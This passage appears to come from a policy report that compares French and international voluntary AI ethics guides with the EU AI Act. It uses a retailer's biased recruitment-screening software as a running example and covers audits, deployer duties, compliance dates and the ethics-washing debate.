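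Orange has since built its own tool, the AI Carbon Value Navigator, which plots a proposed AI project's financial gain against the carbon it would emit or avoid. The tool was still in testing when Orange described it. It shows the trade-off, but someone still has to decide how much profit justifies an extra tonne of carbon. Orange also complained that the major model providers publish too little data, which leaves companies with rough estimates for generative AI. AFNOR had called access to such data the first challenge in applying its framework.

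International bodies are now working on common methods. ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025) outlines possible metrics, and the Coalition for Sustainable AI lists further projects at the European standards committee CEN, the UN's telecommunications agency and the engineering association IEEE. The same list includes an unrelated project, also called Impact AI, which was founded in 2025 to audit the social and ecological effects of AI and is run by a German research institute with Greenpeace and the Economy for the Common Good.

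## How the guides compare with other frameworks and with the law

Impact AI's 2020 self-assessment covers only a company's governance. Other frameworks assess individual systems or bring in outside auditors, and the AI Act adds fines. This section compares them by what the company assesses, how it scores the result, what evidence it needs, who checks the assessment, and what happens if the company fails.

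### The other frameworks

The EU's expert group published its guidelines in April 2019, which set out seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. In July 2020 it turned them into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire that a team fills in about one AI system. An online version converts the answers into a diagram of strengths and weaknesses.

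Numeum based its *Guide pratique pour des IA éthiques* (2021) on seven workshops with more than 350 participants in late 2020. A company first sets up AI governance at the highest level. For each project, it then answers 21 yes/no questions, such as whether the system helps to make decisions about people, and uses a matrix to match them to eleven ethical topics. Finally, it applies the recommendations on the relevant topics. The guide gives no total score, and the company decides for itself how large the risk is and how far to follow the advice. For governance, Numeum refers readers to chapters 3 and 4 of Impact AI's guide.

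Companies can also sign Numeum's manifesto, which commits them to follow the guide's recommendations where applicable, promote ethical AI and help improve the guide. ActuIA reported that about thirty organisations had signed by the launch, including Accenture and Orange's business services arm.

The Substra Foundation rates an organisation's data science on about 30 items, with a maximum score of 100. In 2020 it considered 50 a very advanced level, so a company that scored 45 was close to that level despite having less than half the maximum. The foundation planned to award a label to organisations that reached a minimum score and passed a small audit of randomly chosen answers.

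Hub France IA, an association of start-ups, companies and public bodies, published *L'IA Éthique en pratique* in 2024. It sets out seven principles, close to those of the EU group, and a maturity grid that arranges recommended actions by stage in a system's life. A team compares its current practice with the grid and draws up a plan. The association warns against treating the grid as a checklist, because a company must first decide what a principle means in its own case. A retailer that uses software to shortlist job applicants, for instance, could want equal shortlist rates for men and women, or only equal treatment of equally qualified applicants, and the same software might meet one standard but not the other.

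The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI applies the organisation's six-step method for responsible business conduct. A company adopts a policy, identifies possible harms, prevents or reduces them, tracks the results, reports on them and helps repair any harm done. The method also covers harm linked to the company's suppliers and customers.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation assesses risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects any problems it finds. An independent body can then certify that the system meets the standard.

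| Framework | What the company assesses | Scoring | Evidence | Who checks | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact AI, 2020 | The company | Five levels for each of four themes | No known requirement | The company | No penalty |
| ALTAI | One AI system | Diagram by requirement | The team's answers | The company | No penalty |
| Numeum, 2021 | One project, after company governance | 21 yes/no answers, no total | The team's answers | The company | No penalty |
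| Substra Foundation | The organisation's data science | Out of 100 | Answers on about 30 points | The company; an auditor for the label | No label |
| Hub France IA | One project over its whole life | Maturity levels | Comparison with recommended actions | The company | A plan for improvement |
| OECD | A process for handling harm | None | Records and public reporting | The company; a national contact point may examine complaints | Mediation, no fine |
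| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system | Conforms or not | Documents, records and interviews | A certification body | Corrections, or no certificate |
| AI Act, recruitment software | One system, and how companies build and use it | Complies or not | Technical documentation, tests and logs | The supplier, then the authorities | Fines or withdrawal of the system |

### The recruitment software under each framework

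In the retailer's case, 12 of every 100 men but only 8 of every 100 women reach the shortlist. A low governance score for protocols and tools would indicate that the retailer tests too little, but it wouldn't reveal this gap. Numeum's matrix has more relevant questions, and its guide cites Amazon's sexist recruitment tool as a reason for public distrust. The retailer would answer yes to the questions on decisions about people, ready-made components and outside partners, but it may not know whether the supplier trained the model on a single source of data, as another question requires. Hub France IA's grid would help the retailer separate what it should do itself from what it should demand of the supplier.

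With ALTAI, the team would consider whether it has a procedure for avoiding unfair bias, whether the data represent the people concerned, and whether it explains the system's decisions. These are the right subjects, but a team could truthfully report that it tests for bias and still have a gap of 12 to 8, so the answers are useful only if the team attaches the results. To test its explanations, the retailer could give ten rejected applicants the reasons for their scores and find out how many understand them.

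An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would want proof that the process works: the software's entry in an inventory, a dated risk assessment, the name of the person responsible, monitoring results and a record of what the retailer did about them. A retailer that never looked for the gap would struggle to produce these, but one that found it, investigated and documented a reasonable response could pass even if some of the gap remained.

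The strength of an audit also depends on how much the auditor checks. If an auditor for the Substra label sampled 5 of 30 answers and the retailer had exaggerated one, the auditor would have a one in six chance of examining it. With three exaggerated answers, the chance of examining at least one would be about 43 percent.

Under the OECD's method, the retailer would also have to consider the women whom the software wrongly marked down. Correcting the software helps only later applicants, so a remedy for these women would mean rereading their applications.

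### What the AI Act requires of the software

The Act applies its strictest rules, short of a ban, to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated tools for matching and ranking job applicants as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems in high-risk categories that pose no significant risk, but the Commission says a comparable recruitment system does not qualify because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

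The retailer can't avoid the classification by having a recruiter make the final choice. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool may be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances, even when a person formally decides. The retailer's tool has that influence because nobody reads the 4,500 low-scoring applications.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which here is the supplier. It must manage risks, check its data for bias, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and assess whether the system conforms to the law. If the retailer trained its own model, it would be the provider and have these duties.

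In this group of high-risk uses, outside bodies currently assess conformity only for biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A supplier of recruitment software therefore assesses itself, much as it would with a voluntary guide, but authorities can demand the documentation and impose penalties. The maximum penalty for most breaches is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a site that reproduces the law.

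The retailer is a "deployer", a company that uses an AI system in its work. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary lists a deployer's duties. The retailer must follow the supplier's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. Applicants can complain to an authority and obtain an explanation of an individual decision.

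The supplier's instructions will probably determine whether the retailer has to compare the shortlist rates of men and women. The 2026 amendments allow deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, but explicitly do not oblige them to look for it. Sensitive data include ethnic origin and disability, but not sex. The comparison is one of the most useful checks in the voluntary guides, and it could therefore remain voluntary for the retailer, although discrimination law provides a good reason to do it.

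### Which recommendations became duties, and when

The Act's rules for recruitment software were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027. At 5,000 applications a year, the retailer will score almost 6,700 in the extra 16 months. Existing equality and data protection law covers those applications, but the Act's rules for high-risk systems don't.

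| Recommendation in the guides | Duty under the AI Act | For whom | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train staff | Support staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; weaker since 27 July 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Design chatbots so that users know | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content | Add machine-readable marks | Providers | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
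| Check data for bias, document the system, allow human oversight | Requirements for high-risk systems | Providers of recruitment software and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversee and monitor the system, inform those affected | Duties of Article 26 | Deployers of the same systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Carry out similar checks on AI in regulated products | Requirements for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
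| Adopt an ethics charter, set up an ethics committee | No general duty | None | No date |

Following environmental advice remains largely voluntary. Hub France IA matches each of the seven European principles to articles of the EU AI Act. It matches social and environmental well-being to Article 95, which covers voluntary codes of conduct. Companies that use AI have no general duty to follow Impact AI's 2022 toolbox.

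Older systems have a large exemption. A supplier that sells the first copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, and its customers are exempt too. The exemption ends if the supplier significantly changes the design. It is unclear how often ordinary updates will count as significant, so the retailer should ask for the date the first copy was sold and a record of later changes.

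The European Union justified the delay by citing a lack of technical standards and national authorities. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then only one harmonised standard was out, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption, though the work behind it would still be useful.

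In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments more cosmetic than real. Her criticism suggests companies shouldn't count on the delay to spare them the main requirements.

French associations began preparing companies before the EU settled these dates. Impact AI and datacraft held an AI Act Day in December 2022, and Numeum published a guide to governance under the Act in 2025. The dates in guidance from 2025 are worth checking against the amended law.

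### The dispute over voluntary guides

*Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (Ben Wagner, 2018) argued that companies can use ethics as a convenient alternative to binding rules. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the EU's expert group, made a similar complaint in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), objecting that industry had too much influence on the group and that "red lines" had been removed from its guidelines. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Brent Mittelstadt, 2019) identified enforcement as the main problem. Doctors can lose their licence for violating professional ethics, but AI developers have no comparable system of accountability.

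All three wrote before Impact AI published its 2020 guide, but Mittelstadt's argument still applies to it, since a company can give itself a low score and change nothing. Numeum's manifesto is slightly more demanding because signatories make a public promise, but the terms ActuIA reported include no audit or penalty.

Defenders see the guides as preparation for the law. Renaud Vedel, the government's AI coordinator, and Katya Lainé of Numeum presented the 2021 guide as a voluntary code of conduct that would help companies prepare for the coming EU rules. Hub France IA's working group started its guide in 2021 for the same reason and published a first version in 2023, before the Act was final. The association also argues that ethical work can respond to new technology faster than legislation. Its 2024 edition supports this to some extent, since it added generative AI about two years after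 ChatGPT's release.

The claim that voluntary guides postpone binding rules looks weak in this case. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, four months after Impact AI's guide, and the official reasons for the 2026 delay concern standards and authorities. But the critics have a point about staff training. The original Act obliged companies to ensure sufficient AI literacy. After consulting stakeholders, the EU weakened this to a duty to take measures that support literacy. Under the amendments, literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations, which is the kind of reliance on goodwill that the critics warned about.

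Impact AI's members also wanted the government to use their experience when amending rules. This can benefit everyone, because officials need to know which checks a company can carry out. It becomes a problem when companies alone decide what is practical, since a check that is expensive for the retailer may benefit the applicants enough to easily justify the expense.

### Generative AI and agents

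Much of the older governance advice, such as naming someone who can stop a system, also applies to generative AI. But the retailer's procedures may never be applied if a recruiter pastes applications into a public chatbot without asking anyone. Hub France IA's *Premiers pas vers l’IA de Confiance*, 2025 guidance for large organisations, covers this unapproved use, known as "shadow AI", and recommends a register of all AI systems, including those from suppliers.

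Advice about data is harder to transfer to companies that rent a general-purpose model. Numeum told developers to control their sources of training data and to avoid indiscriminate collection from the web, which these companies cannot do. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission has been able since August 2026 to enforce the rule that providers of such models publish a summary of their training content. But a summary won't show how the model treats career breaks. The retailer would have to test this itself, for example by submitting the same application 50 times with parental leave and 50 times without it. Repetition matters because a generative model can give different answers to the same question.

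The older guides are least suited to agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Numeum deliberately excluded systems that make decisions with complete autonomy. If an agent reads applications, rejects candidates and sends the letters, a recruiter who checks a sample the following week is too late to stop a mistaken rejection from going out. The retailer would need to decide in advance which actions require approval, and to log every action the agent takes. The EU's 2026 amendments include "agentic AI" in a list of technologies used to define the competence of outside assessors, but that list contains no instructions for employers.

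A company's legal position can also change with how it uses a general-purpose system. If the retailer turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, it may become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, but under the amended Act it does not have this duty if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The retailer should therefore read the chatbot's terms of use before using it to rank applicants.
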